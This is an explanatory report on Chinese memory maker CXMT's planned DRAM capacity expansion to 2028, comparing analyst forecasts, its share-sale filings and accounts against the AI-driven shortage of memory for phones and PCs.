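# CXMT's DRAM expansion to 2028 and the AI memory shortage

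## What DRAM is, why AI has made it scarce, and who CXMT is

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is a Chinese company that makes DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the fast memory that phones, PCs and servers use to hold whatever they are working on. It is China's largest DRAM maker and the world's fourth largest, well behind South Korea's Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix and the American company Micron Technology. DRAM has been scarce since late 2025, mainly because the companies that run AI data centres are buying so much of it, and its price has risen several times over. CXMT is building new factories during this shortage, but it is uncertain how much memory they will add by 2028 and whether people buying a phone or a laptop will notice.

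### From wafer to working memory

A DRAM chip stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as electric charge on a microscopic capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every bit many times a second (hence "dynamic"), and it loses its data when the power goes off. But a processor can access data in DRAM far faster than on a disk or a flash drive.

Manufacturers sell DRAM in a few main forms. DDR goes mostly into servers and desktop computers, and LPDDR, the low-power version, into smartphones, tablets, laptops and wearable devices, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). DDR and LPDDR both count as standard DRAM. The number in a name marks the generation, so DDR5 succeeds DDR4. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM chips with vertical connections running through it. It sits beside an AI processor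 and feeds it data much faster than ordinary modules could. AI servers also need a lot of standard DRAM, both LPDDR5X, which phones also use, and DDR5 on server modules called RDIMMs.

All of these begin as a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The factory lays down a thin film, prints a circuit pattern on it with light, and etches away the unwanted material, repeating this cycle over hundreds of steps that take months. The finished wafer carries hundreds of identical chips. Machines test each one, a saw cuts the disc apart, and a packaging plant encloses the good chips and tests them again.

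The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month, which is the number of discs it can start processing. Buyers care about working bits, and the two are related roughly like this:

working bits per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × bits per chip × yield

Yield is the fraction of chips that work. A newer process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) shrinks the cells, so more bits fit on each wafer. If a factory fits a third fewer bits on each wafer than a rival, and its yield is 80% where the rival's is 90%, it will produce about 59% as much memory from the same number of wafers.

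In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expect CXMT to have about 17% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity at the end of 2027 but only 12% of the bits shipped that year. Part of that gap is timing, since a factory that opens late in the year ships little before the year ends. Most of the rest is because CXMT gets fewer bits from each wafer than the industry average.

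### How AI servers crowd out phones and PCs

A Micron executive estimated that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation (S&P Global, 2026). Micron sells both and has an interest in memory looking scarce, but Wang and colleagues use a similar ratio in their model.

One reason is that an HBM chip takes up more area per bit than ordinary DRAM, partly because the vertical connections need room. It also has to meet stricter performance requirements, so more chips fail testing. Manufacturers then stack the chips, and a single bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer is added successfully 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-layer stacks will work, and about 89% of twelve-layer ones. Actual losses can be much higher.

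If a manufacturer moves 30,000 wafers a month from DDR5 to HBM, buyers of standard DRAM lose the output of those wafers. AI customers gain only as many bits as about 10,000 DDR5 wafers would provide, because HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit. Although no factory has closed, the world's total supply of memory falls by the equivalent of about 20,000 DDR5 wafers a month.

A second squeeze has since added to the first. The Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce pointed out in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) that HBM and DDR5 compete for the same production capacity. It predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM in 2026, which would give suppliers a reason to favour DDR5 for servers. This seems to have happened, since Wang and colleagues found that standard DRAM was earning higher margins than HBM by the first quarter of 2026.

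Demand had changed too. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, rely more on a server's ordinary processors (CPUs) than earlier AI services did, and those processors use standard DRAM. Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, estimates that cloud AI systems used to have four graphics processors for every CPU and now have two, and that the ratio is heading towards one to one. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each CPU socket comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. These figures come from 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's results for the third quarter of 2026. HBM revenue had nearly doubled, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because DDR revenue rose 500% on the year and LPDDR revenue almost 400%.

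In late 2026, phone makers are competing with data centres for ordinary memory, while HBM uses wafers that could have made more of it. World DRAM output is still growing, by about 24% in 2026 according to a Counterpoint estimate reported by SemiMedia. But suppliers set aside most of their additional capacity for servers in the second quarter, when their inventories were at historic lows, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that TrendForce sees phone allocations remaining tight in the fourth quarter even though phone production is shrinking, and that the supply of PC memory may contract in 2027. PC makers expect that contraction and are buying heavily now, which pushes prices up further. Even server buyers cannot get all the memory they want, because packaging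 and testing capacity is also short.

Cloud companies can outbid almost anyone for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that the largest of them would raise capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with DRAM and flash storage taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Much of that rise comes from higher prices rather than volume, so the percentages overstate how much extra memory these firms will receive, but they do show how much the firms will pay before they cut their orders.

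Contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers, rose most steeply in early 2026. TrendForce forecast that standard DRAM would rise 90–95% in the first quarter from the previous quarter (I-Connect007, *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*). For the fourth quarter it forecasts a rise of 10–15%, or 15–20% with HBM included (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). Prices are already very high and still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce attributes the slowdown to long-term agreements, which now cap the price on nearly half of all purchases, and to PC and smartphone makers being close to the most they can absorb. It also expects suppliers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter, but doesn't list that as a reason for the slowdown.

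*中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that Counterpoint put the average selling price of DRAM in the third quarter at $1.90 per gigabit. At eight gigabits to a gigabyte, that is about $15 per gigabyte, or $243 for the 16 gigabytes in an ordinary laptop. The average covers every kind of DRAM, including HBM, so a laptop maker's actual cost will differ. Bits shipped rose by only about 4% that quarter, and nearly all of the boom in revenue has come from higher prices.

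### Where CXMT came from

CXMT began in 2016 as a joint venture of sorts between Zhu Yiming, founder of the chip-design company GigaDevice, and the city government of Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. Wang and colleagues give a detailed history. Zhu had neither a DRAM design nor any protection against the patents of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three remaining large makers. The first phase cost 18 billion yuan, of which Hefei's state investment funds put up 14.4 billion, or 80%. They kept funding the company through almost a decade of losses. State investors still held more than 30% when CXMT prepared to list its shares in Shanghai in July 2026.

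CXMT's technology came from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in January 2009. A Canadian patent-licensing group bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications for some 30 million euros in 2015, and licensed a large set of them to CXMT in December 2019. The most useful part of this technology was a cell design called the buried wordline. The wordline is the wire that switches a row of transistors on and off. Qimonda's engineers put it in a trench instead of running it across the surface, which cut the area of a cell by a quarter. The three leading DRAM makers use the same basic architecture today.

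Patents expire, and they don't contain all the knowledge needed to run a factory. CXMT hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led technology development at Qimonda, and recruited engineers from American, Korean and Taiwanese companies. Some of that recruitment has led Korean prosecutors to charge former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. Wang and colleagues think CXMT has been able to keep moving to newer nodes more because of these people than because of the documents.

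CXMT sells almost nothing but standard DRAM. In 2025, LPDDR made up 66% of its revenue and DDR 32%, according to prospectus figures reported by Yicai. This focus put it in a good position when its larger competitors turned to servers and HBM. TrendForce's *CXMT* (2025) partly attributed the company's rapid expansion to a shortage of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, left by the Korean and American suppliers.

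### How large CXMT is now

These are Counterpoint Research's estimates of each maker's share of world DRAM revenue, taken from its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from 박.

| Quarter | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron | CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 33% | 39% | 22% | 4% |
| Q3 2025 | 33% | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| Q4 2025 | 36% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| Q1 2026 | 38% | 29% | 22% | 8% |
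| Q2 2026 | 38% | 25% | 24% | 10% |
| Q3 2026 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 9% |

TrendForce's *CXMT DDR5 Reportedly Tops 9,000 MT/s on AMD Platform* (2026) gives a figure of 7.6% for the first quarter of 2026, close to Counterpoint's 8%. The 9% for the third quarter is also consistent with CXMT's reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan (about $17.7 billion), which is roughly 9% of the $192.6 billion that TrendForce gives for the whole industry.

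CXMT's share by bits is also about 9%, according to Counterpoint Research (2026) in July. In 2025, however, CXMT shipped 9% of the world's bits but took in only about 5% of the revenue, according to Wang and colleagues, because its competitors sold HBM and server memory at much higher prices per bit. Then standard DRAM became so expensive that most of this premium disappeared. By the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's average price was only 5–10% below that of the three leaders.

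Guo Tao, an AI expert interviewed in China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026), attributed CXMT's rise more to its better yields, added capacity and maturing products than to the larger makers' turn to HBM, which he called a secondary help. Those improvements surely kept CXMT competitive as the market grew, but higher prices seem to explain much more of its rise. Its revenue share doubled in a year when its share of bits seems to have barely changed, and in the first quarter of 2026 its shipments rose by 11% while its average price rose by 57%.

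CXMT's shares of DRAM bits and revenue will probably diverge again. Counterpoint expects CXMT to lose some revenue share as its competitors ship HBM4, the newest and most expensive generation of HBM. In Counterpoint's base case, CXMT has 11% of the bits and 9% of the revenue in 2028.

### Two claims about 2028

In October 2026, press reports attributed two forecasts to Counterpoint and TrendForce: that CXMT's capacity, then about 320,000 wafers a month, will nearly double by 2028, and that ordinary buyers should still expect little relief from the shortage.

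The first claim is about wafers, and it could come true even if the number of working bits grows by more than that or by much less. The second depends not only on CXMT's output but also on what the three larger makers build, how much memory AI continues to use, and who gets CXMT's chips. Those chips may not all go into phones and PCs, because SemiMedia lists CXMT, along with Samsung and SK Hynix, among the makers now moving capacity to DDR5 for servers.

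## What analysts forecast for CXMT's capacity

CXMT does not disclose how many wafers it can process in a month, according to *CXMT Deep Dive*, a study by the investment newsletter 404kresearch. The figure of 320,000 wafers a month in the October press reports is therefore an outside estimate, like every other figure for its capacity. Most published forecasts for 2028 are well below double that number.

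### Where the October figures came from

The claim that CXMT will nearly double its capacity reached most readers third-hand. An account on X, P Equity Research, posted a set of forecasts and credited them to Counterpoint and TrendForce. The hardware site Wccftech reported on the post, and on 19 October TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028* repeated Wccftech's story. The forecasts start at around 320,000 wafers a month this year and then rise to 420,000, and TechRadar described the full increase as a possible doubling by 2028. An exact doubling would be 640,000 wafers a month, and "nearly double" suggests about 600,000.

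The two lower numbers almost certainly come from Counterpoint Research. In a statement on 15 July 2026, the day before CXMT's share offering, it put capacity at 320,000 wafers a month and expected 420,000 by 2027. Its schedule after 2027 is slower than the one in the October reports. It wrote that CXMT aims to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035. If capacity grows evenly from 420,000 at the end of 2027 to 640,000 at the end of 2030, it will be about 493,000 at the end of 2028, 54% more than in July 2026.

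Counterpoint Research also sells a longer report on CXMT, which it says covers the company's expansion plans and its market share in 2028. A faster forecast for 2028 may come from that report, but it would be hard to reconcile with the July statement. Growing from 420,000 to 600,000 wafers a month in a year means adding 180,000, and Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis don't expect any DRAM maker, including Samsung, to add more than 115,000 in 2028.

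TrendForce's role is less clear. In August it reported in a news item on its website that CXMT's capacity would rise from around 300,000 wafers a month to 350,000 by the end of 2026 and about 500,000 by the end of 2028. The figures came from Dealsite, a Korean business news outlet. TrendForce's news desk works independently of its research team, so the item is not a TrendForce forecast, although someone quoting it on social media could easily mistake it for one. An increase from 320,000 to 500,000 would also be only 56%.

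The forecast of a doubling by 2028 may be Counterpoint's forecast for 2030 with the date changed. It may also come from an August Reuters report, relayed by Tom's Hardware, that CXMT's capacity could more than double to over 600,000 wafers a month if every announced project goes ahead. That total has no firm date.

The most charitable explanation is a change of baseline. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's capacity was about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will be 500,000 at the end of 2028. That is an increase of 89%, or "nearly double". But the 320,000 figure is for mid-2026, after part of that growth had happened. Nearly doubling it gives about 100,000 more wafers a month than Wang and colleagues forecast.

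Other CXMT figures have similarly changed as websites repeated them. The August Tom's Hardware article also cited P Equity Research for a prediction by Dan Niles, an investment banker, that China's share of the DRAM market could reach 30% by 2030, but the article's headline presented this as CXMT's own target. In July, TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) covered a forecast by the investment-research firm Citrini Research, in which 720,000 is Samsung's capacity and CXMT's is 350,000.

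### The forecasts side by side

Wang and colleagues track each factory's construction and check their estimates against CXMT's filings. Citrini built what it calls a bottom-up model, which Tom's Hardware describes in *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. The Japanese bank Nomura published its forecast on 27 July, CXMT's first day of trading, as part of its case for buying the shares. It set a price target of 116 yuan, against an issue price of 8.66 yuan, and could justify that target only if capacity grew rapidly.

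The table gives wafers per month at the end of each year unless it says otherwise.

| Forecast | Published (2026) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | Method and definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | June | 350,000 | 420,000 | 500,000 | – | Factory tracking and filings; total includes HBM |
| Counterpoint Research | July | 320,000 (in July) | 420,000 | – | about 640,000 | Market research; the 2030 figure is CXMT's aim |
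| Citrini, in Tom's Hardware | July | 350,000 | – | – | 950,000 | Bottom-up model of wafers started |
| Nomura, in 404kresearch | July | 350,000 | 450,000 | 550,000 | – | Bank's earnings model; nominal capacity |
| Dealsite, in TrendForce | August | 350,000 | – | 500,000 | – | Press report, no method given |
| P Equity Research, in TechRadar | October | 320,000 (this year) | 420,000 | up to about 640,000 | – | Social-media post crediting Counterpoint and TrendForce |

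Four of the six forecasts put capacity at 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. The same figure appears in the headline of Li (2026), *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*. Counterpoint's 320,000 is consistent with this, since a company growing steadily from 265,000 in December 2025 to 350,000 in December 2026 would pass 320,000 around late summer.

The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all appeared within about two months of each other and analysts who cover the same company read each other's work. For the end of 2026, Nomura's earnings model uses 350,000 wafers a month, but an appendix to the same report gives CXMT's own target as 300,000. 404kresearch lists this conflict among the report's errors. In August, Tom's Hardware put current capacity at about 300,000, based on unofficial reports that each of CXMT's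 three factories can process around 100,000 wafers a month. Outsiders probably can't estimate capacity in the summer of 2026 more precisely than 300,000 to 320,000.

CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* reports an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese memory makers could together add 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, across DRAM and flash storage. If CXMT adds the 85,000 that Wang and colleagues expect, the other Chinese makers would add 35,000 to 55,000. That seems reasonable, since China's main flash maker is expanding too.

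The dated forecasts for 2028 run from 500,000 to 550,000 wafers a month, or 56% to 72% above 320,000. They differ mostly over Shanghai, where CXMT is building a new site. Nomura expects CXMT to add 100,000 wafers a month in each of 2027 and 2028. Its sanctions scenario removes two Shanghai phases with a combined capacity of 200,000, the same amount it adds over those two years. That would leave CXMT with 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, and Nomura estimates that its revenue that year would be 30% lower. Wang and colleagues also count on Shanghai, but they expect much of the growth in 2027 to come from CXMT finishing its expansions in Hefei and Beijing.

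Wang and colleagues say the Shanghai site could eventually have capacity for more than 400,000 wafers a month, so CXMT could grow faster than in any of these forecasts. They doubt it can do so soon, because factories take a long time to build and they see no sign of a faster schedule in the construction they track. They also think CXMT has little reason to rush, since it earns so much at today's prices.

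A new production line usually needs nine to twelve months to reach a meaningful yield, as CRN Asia notes, so the memory CXMT sells during 2028 will come mainly from capacity it already had at the end of 2027. Averaging the year-end figures from Wang and colleagues gives about 308,000 wafers a month over 2026 and 460,000 over 2028, an increase of about 50%.

Nomura makes a similar adjustment and also allows for defects. It converts its forecast capacity of 550,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028 into an "effective" output of about 400,000 a month for the year. The calculation is roughly an average capacity of 500,000 during 2028 multiplied by the 75–85% of output that is good. Comparing Nomura's 400,000 with Counterpoint's 420,000 for 2027 would wrongly suggest that Nomura expects CXMT to shrink.

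Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add more capacity in 2026 than any of the three larger makers, with 85,000 of the 190,000 wafers a month that the four companies add together. In 2028, when its competitors expand faster than in 2026, they expect CXMT to add the least, with 80,000 out of 395,000. CXMT's share of world capacity would therefore stay at about 17% between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, despite its expansion.

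### How much of the growth is standard DRAM

All the totals above include more than standard DRAM, and HBM will take some of the new wafers. Wang and colleagues estimate how many, and the last column here shows their totals minus their HBM figures.

| End of year | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM | Standard DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 260,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 320,000 |
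| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 365,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

Capacity for standard DRAM rises 25%, from 320,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 400,000 at the end of 2028. (Counterpoint's matching figure of 320,000 is a coincidence, since it was estimating total capacity in July.) Of the 150,000 wafers a month that CXMT adds in those two years, 70,000 are for HBM. CXMT also adds less standard DRAM capacity each year, going from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 45,000 in 2027 and 35,000 in 2028, while its total additions hold fairly steady.

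In the HBM column, the 2025 figure is better supported than those for 2027 and 2028. Wang and colleagues could check it against CXMT's filings, since almost all of the company's revenue that year came from standard DRAM. For 2027 and 2028, they assume that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM, because American export controls restrict sales of advanced HBM to China and Chinese companies that design AI processors need a domestic supplier.

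CXMT would have good commercial reasons to resist, since standard DRAM is more profitable now and needs far fewer wafers per bit. It is also still struggling to produce a steady supply of eight-layer HBM3, which its competitors have moved beyond. Wang and colleagues think it may skip HBM3 and go straight to the improved version, HBM3E.

MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint Research, expects HBM production to start sooner. In *CXMT's blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026), Hwang said that CXMT was aiming to produce HBM from the end of 2026 and that the new Shanghai factory "is geared to produce AI chips, including HBM". If so, the capacity that CXMT adds last is the least likely to make memory for phones. This would matter most under Nomura's forecast, in which Shanghai's planned capacity equals all of the growth after 2026.

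Some reports have forecast a larger and earlier shift to HBM. Wccftech's Zuhair reported in February that CXMT planned to give a large part of its DRAM production to HBM3. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post from May, puts the amount at about 20% of output, or 60,000 wafers a month, with mass production by the end of 2026. That schedule now looks premature, because Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Even the 30,000 wafers that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to allocate to HBM by the end of December may be too many.

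Counterpoint's estimate that CXMT could have HBM revenue of $2 billion by 2028 also suggests a smaller HBM business than the one in the table. The figures from Wang and colleagues imply that CXMT would use an average of about 78,000 wafers a month for HBM that year, in which case $2 billion would be only about $2,150 per wafer. Nomura expects an average CXMT wafer to bring in $21,000–25,000 in 2027 and 2028. An HBM wafer with a third as many bits, sold at the same price per bit, would bring in $7,000 or more, so CXMT would need only 20,000 to 24,000 of them a month to earn $2 billion in a year. Counterpoint either assumes a much smaller programme or expects most of the stacks to fail.

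The amount of standard DRAM CXMT can offer depends heavily on the size of its HBM programme. If CXMT kept HBM at 30,000 wafers a month and still reached 500,000 in total, its standard capacity would grow by 47% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. With Nomura's total of 550,000, the growth would be a little over 60%. No reasonable assumption about HBM would bring standard capacity close to doubling under these forecasts.

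### Citrini's forecast and China's other DRAM makers

Citrini's forecast for 2030 is far higher than anyone else's. To grow from 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 950,000 in 2030, CXMT would have to add an average of 150,000 each year, about twice the pace that Wang and colleagues expect for 2027 and 2028. The table in Tom's Hardware has no CXMT figures for the years in between. If capacity grew by the same percentage each year, it would reach about 577,000 at the end of 2028, and if it grew by the same number of wafers, it would reach 650,000. Apart from the October post, Citrini's is therefore the only one of these forecasts that could imply a near-doubling from 320,000 by 2028.

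CXMT's past growth is part of the case for such a pace. TweakTown's *China's CXMT is on track to nearly match Micron's DRAM production capacity* reports Citrini's finding that CXMT could make only 40,000 wafers a month in 2020. It has grown since then largely because of state financing and its ability to build factories in about 12 months.

A finished building still needs lithography machines, which print the circuits. Citrini expects Chinese suppliers to provide them. It expects SMEE, a Shanghai toolmaker, to produce immersion DUV machines in volume from late 2026 or early 2027, and a second supplier, SiCarrier, to follow in 2028. It assumes that a lack of lithography tools will no longer limit Chinese DRAM production after that. Tom's Hardware, however, points out that neither company has delivered a commercial immersion machine, and it doesn't expect Chinese tools to produce meaningful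 amounts of DRAM before the early 2030s. Citrini accepts that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, could stop the expansion for a couple of years if it cuts off foreign machines before Chinese ones are ready.

The 950,000 forecast therefore depends on Chinese toolmakers quickly succeeding at something they haven't yet done. It is useful as an upper limit, but treating it as a central estimate would require much stronger evidence about the machines than anyone has offered.

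Citrini also looks beyond CXMT. It reports that China's central government is pressing the company to share its technology with three smaller makers, to ease shortages inside China. Their planned capacity is large:

| Maker | Situation in 2026 | Wafers per month in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 350,000 expected by the end of the year | 950,000 |
| YMTC, a flash-memory maker, and its subsidiary XMC | About 50,000 of DRAM projected at a factory in Wuhan | 200,000 |
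| Swaysure | Building finished in Shenzhen, with room for 140,000 | 140,000 |
| JHICC | First phase of 60,000 due to receive equipment by the end of the year | 120,000 |

These add up to 1.41 million wafers a month in 2030. Citrini's model also puts China's capacity at 600,000 in the nearer future, excluding the factories that Korean companies run there. That total includes 140,000 for Swaysure and 60,000 for JHICC, and Tom's Hardware notes that it applies only if all of these factories start operating. A third of the 600,000 is therefore space for equipment rather than working production lines.

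The three smaller makers could matter a good deal by 2028. Together they have room for about 250,000 wafers a month in the near term, more than the 150,000 Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add over 2027 and 2028. But they would need the same kinds of machines as CXMT, and while those are scarce, CXMT can't install a scanner that goes to Swaysure. They would also start with a borrowed process, as CXMT did, and could need years to master it. Adding that 250,000 to the forecast for CXMT would probably overstate how much memory China can produce in 2028.

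### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some past forecasts of CXMT's growth can now be compared with what it built, although the figures for what it built are also estimates. Around the start of 2025, for example, AleksandarK's *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips* cited Citigroup's figures of 100,000 wafers a month at one Hefei factory and 50,000 at another. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported 200,000 a month for the first quarter of 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from CXMT's Beijing factory, which Citigroup's two figures leave out.

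Analysts' clearest error was in their early projections of 2025 output. DIGITIMES reported in April 2025 that these had CXMT producing only 20% more wafers than in 2024. By then the research firm Omdia was forecasting 2.73 million wafers for the year, up 68% from 1.62 million in 2024. The early projections implied about 162,000 wafers a month, and Omdia's forecast implied about 228,000. If capacity rose steadily from 200,000 wafers a month in the first quarter to between 265,000 and 280,000 at the end of the year, it averaged roughly 235,000, close to Omdia's forecast and about 70,000 above the early projections.

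DIGITIMES also reported forecasts that CXMT would reach 300,000 wafers a month by 2026. If that meant the start of the year, the forecasts were 7–13% too high, judging by the year-end estimates from Nomura and from Wang and colleagues. CXMT appears to have reached 300,000 by the summer, so the forecasts were at most several months early.

At least one analyst expected much less because of export controls. In a Korean report that SemiWiki reposted, Cha Yong-ho of LS Securities argued that American restrictions were limiting CXMT's expansion, and that it might resume from 2027 if China managed to make its own equipment. But CXMT seems to have added tens of thousands of wafers a month in the first half of 2026. Cha may still be right about the new factory in Shanghai, which Wang and colleagues also expect to start ramping up in 2027.

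Forecasts of market share, by contrast, were too high. *Notes on CXMT and YMTC Production and Plans*, an investor-forum digest of trade-press reports, records a 2025 expectation that CXMT would have about 10% of the DRAM market by late that year, and a TrendForce projection that it could reach 12%. CXMT's official share of revenue in the fourth quarter was 7.67%, according to 404kresearch, and its share of bits for the year was about 9%. TrendForce's 12% was about right if it referred to wafers, since Wang and colleagues put CXMT at 11–13% of world capacity in 2025. CXMT built its factories roughly on time, but they produced less memory and revenue than their size suggested.

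This record gives some reason to think that today's forecasts of wafer capacity are too low. But analysts' 2025 forecasts covered only about a year, and large percentage errors were easier to make when CXMT was small. Its fastest recorded growth was from 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month between early 2024 and early 2025. If it has 350,000 at the end of 2026 and adds 100,000 in each of the next two years, it will reach 550,000 at the end of 2028, which is Nomura's forecast. To double from 320,000 to 640,000 by then, it would have to add 145,000 in each of those years.

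## What CXMT's filings and accounts show

All the capacity forecasts come from outside CXMT. The company's listing documents and first half-year report are good evidence of how much money it has, what it sells and what it tells investors the money is for, but much weaker evidence of future output. In its draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), CXMT described its capacity as far below what the Chinese market needs and promised to build more capacity faster. But the chapter on future plans gives neither a number of wafers nor a date, and it does not include the aim of doubling capacity by 2030 that Counterpoint Research attributes to CXMT.

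### What the share sale was for

When CXMT filed the draft on 30 December 2025, it planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan for three projects.

| Project | Total cost (billion yuan) | From the share sale (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading wafer production lines | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Upgrading DRAM technology | 18.0 | 13.0 |
| Research into future DRAM technology | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | 34.5 | 29.5 |

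The first two projects, worth 20.5 billion yuan of the planned proceeds, will mainly improve CXMT's existing lines. Moving a line to a newer process node means replacing some of its machines. The projects should get more memory out of each wafer, but they probably explain little of the growth in the number of wafers that analysts expect by 2028.

In July 2026 CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.5 billion) at 8.66 yuan a share, according to China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026). That was 28.4 billion yuan more than it had planned, before fees, and an option to issue 15% more shares could take the total to 66.6 billion. The surplus is largely due to timing. In December CXMT had proposed to sell up to 10.6 billion shares, which would have raised 29.5 billion yuan at 2.78 yuan each. Memory prices then rose sharply, and it sold 6.7 billion shares at three times that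 price.

CXMT had little reason in December to plan for a surplus. The draft's chapter on the use of proceeds says the company would cover a shortfall with bank loans or other funds, but it has no provision for extra money. It requires only that all net proceeds go to projects connected with the main business, which would include new factories, further upgrades or HBM.

The surplus matters less than its size suggests, because CXMT now earns so much. CXMT's *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (half-year report summary, 2026) reports 131.2 billion yuan of cash from operations in the first six months of 2026, more than twice what the share sale raised. Between the start of 2022 and June 2025, CXMT spent about 174 billion yuan on buildings, machines and other long-term assets, while its operations brought in only about 2 billion. Investors and lenders paid for nearly all of that expansion. At the rate of early 2026,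 CXMT could pay for a similar expansion with about eight months of cash from operations. A lack of money is now unlikely to limit its growth to 2028, although it still has to finish the buildings and obtain the machines.

### Whether any of the money is for HBM

Wang and colleagues wrote in June that the prospectus does not mention HBM. Three weeks later Counterpoint Research listed HBM3 development among the uses of the proceeds, along with the G5 process node and new manufacturing capacity.

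The draft prospectus supports Wang and colleagues' account of what CXMT has disclosed. None of the three projects is for HBM, and the glossary defines GDDR, a type of memory for graphics cards, but not HBM. Counterpoint Research cites no filing for its list. It was also writing about the full 57.9 billion yuan, so its list may describe what its analysts expect CXMT to do with that larger sum.

CXMT could still spend some of the money on HBM. Research into future DRAM technology, which gets 9 billion yuan, is a broad category, and the company can use its operating cash as it likes. HBM is absent from the prospectus, but Wang and colleagues themselves estimate that CXMT was already using a few wafers for HBM when it filed the draft.

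For comparison, CXMT did not list LPDDR6, the next generation of phone memory, as a product in its prospectus, according to a Taiwanese newspaper cited in TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). By August the company was sending samples to important customers and preparing for mass production. The conflicting accounts of HBM probably mean that CXMT has made no public commitment to fund it from the share sale, so it is unclear how much the company will spend on it.

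### How much of the growth came from price

CXMT's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 150.3 billion yuan, almost ten times the 15.4 billion yuan it reported a year earlier. Net profit attributable to shareholders was 77.6 billion yuan, compared with a loss of 2.3 billion yuan. These figures are unaudited.

CXMT's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, rose from about 79% in the first quarter to 87.59% in the second. TrendForce notes that this is in line with Micron and SK Hynix, which reported 84.9% and 83.2% for their latest quarters. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30% more than its competitors to make each bit of DDR5. A company with such a cost disadvantage can earn margins like these only when prices are extraordinarily high.

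For the first quarter it is possible to separate price from volume. Revenue is bits multiplied by price, so with the 11% rise in shipments and 57% rise in average price that Wang and colleagues estimate, it should have grown from the previous quarter by this factor:

1.11 × 1.57 = 1.74

That is an increase of 74%. Of those 74 percentage points, 11 come from selling more memory at the old price, 57 from charging more for the old amount, and 6 from selling the additional memory at the higher price. Price therefore accounts for between 77% and 85% of the growth, depending on how much of the last 6 points is attributed to it.

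This estimate can be checked against CXMT's accounts. Revenue was 61.8 billion yuan in 2025, of which 32.1 billion came in the first nine months, leaving 29.7 billion for the fourth quarter. *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026) reports revenue of 50.8 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026. That is 71% more than in the previous quarter, close to the calculated 74%.

Revenue then almost doubled in the second quarter, to about 99.5 billion yuan. The gross margins imply that the cost of the chips CXMT sold rose only about 17%, from about 10.6 billion yuan to 12.3 billion. If each bit cost the same to make as before, CXMT shipped about 17% more bits and raised its average price by about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because cost per bit usually falls as a factory ramps up, in which case CXMT shipped more bits and raised prices by less. Even then, higher prices must have accounted for most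 of the revenue growth.

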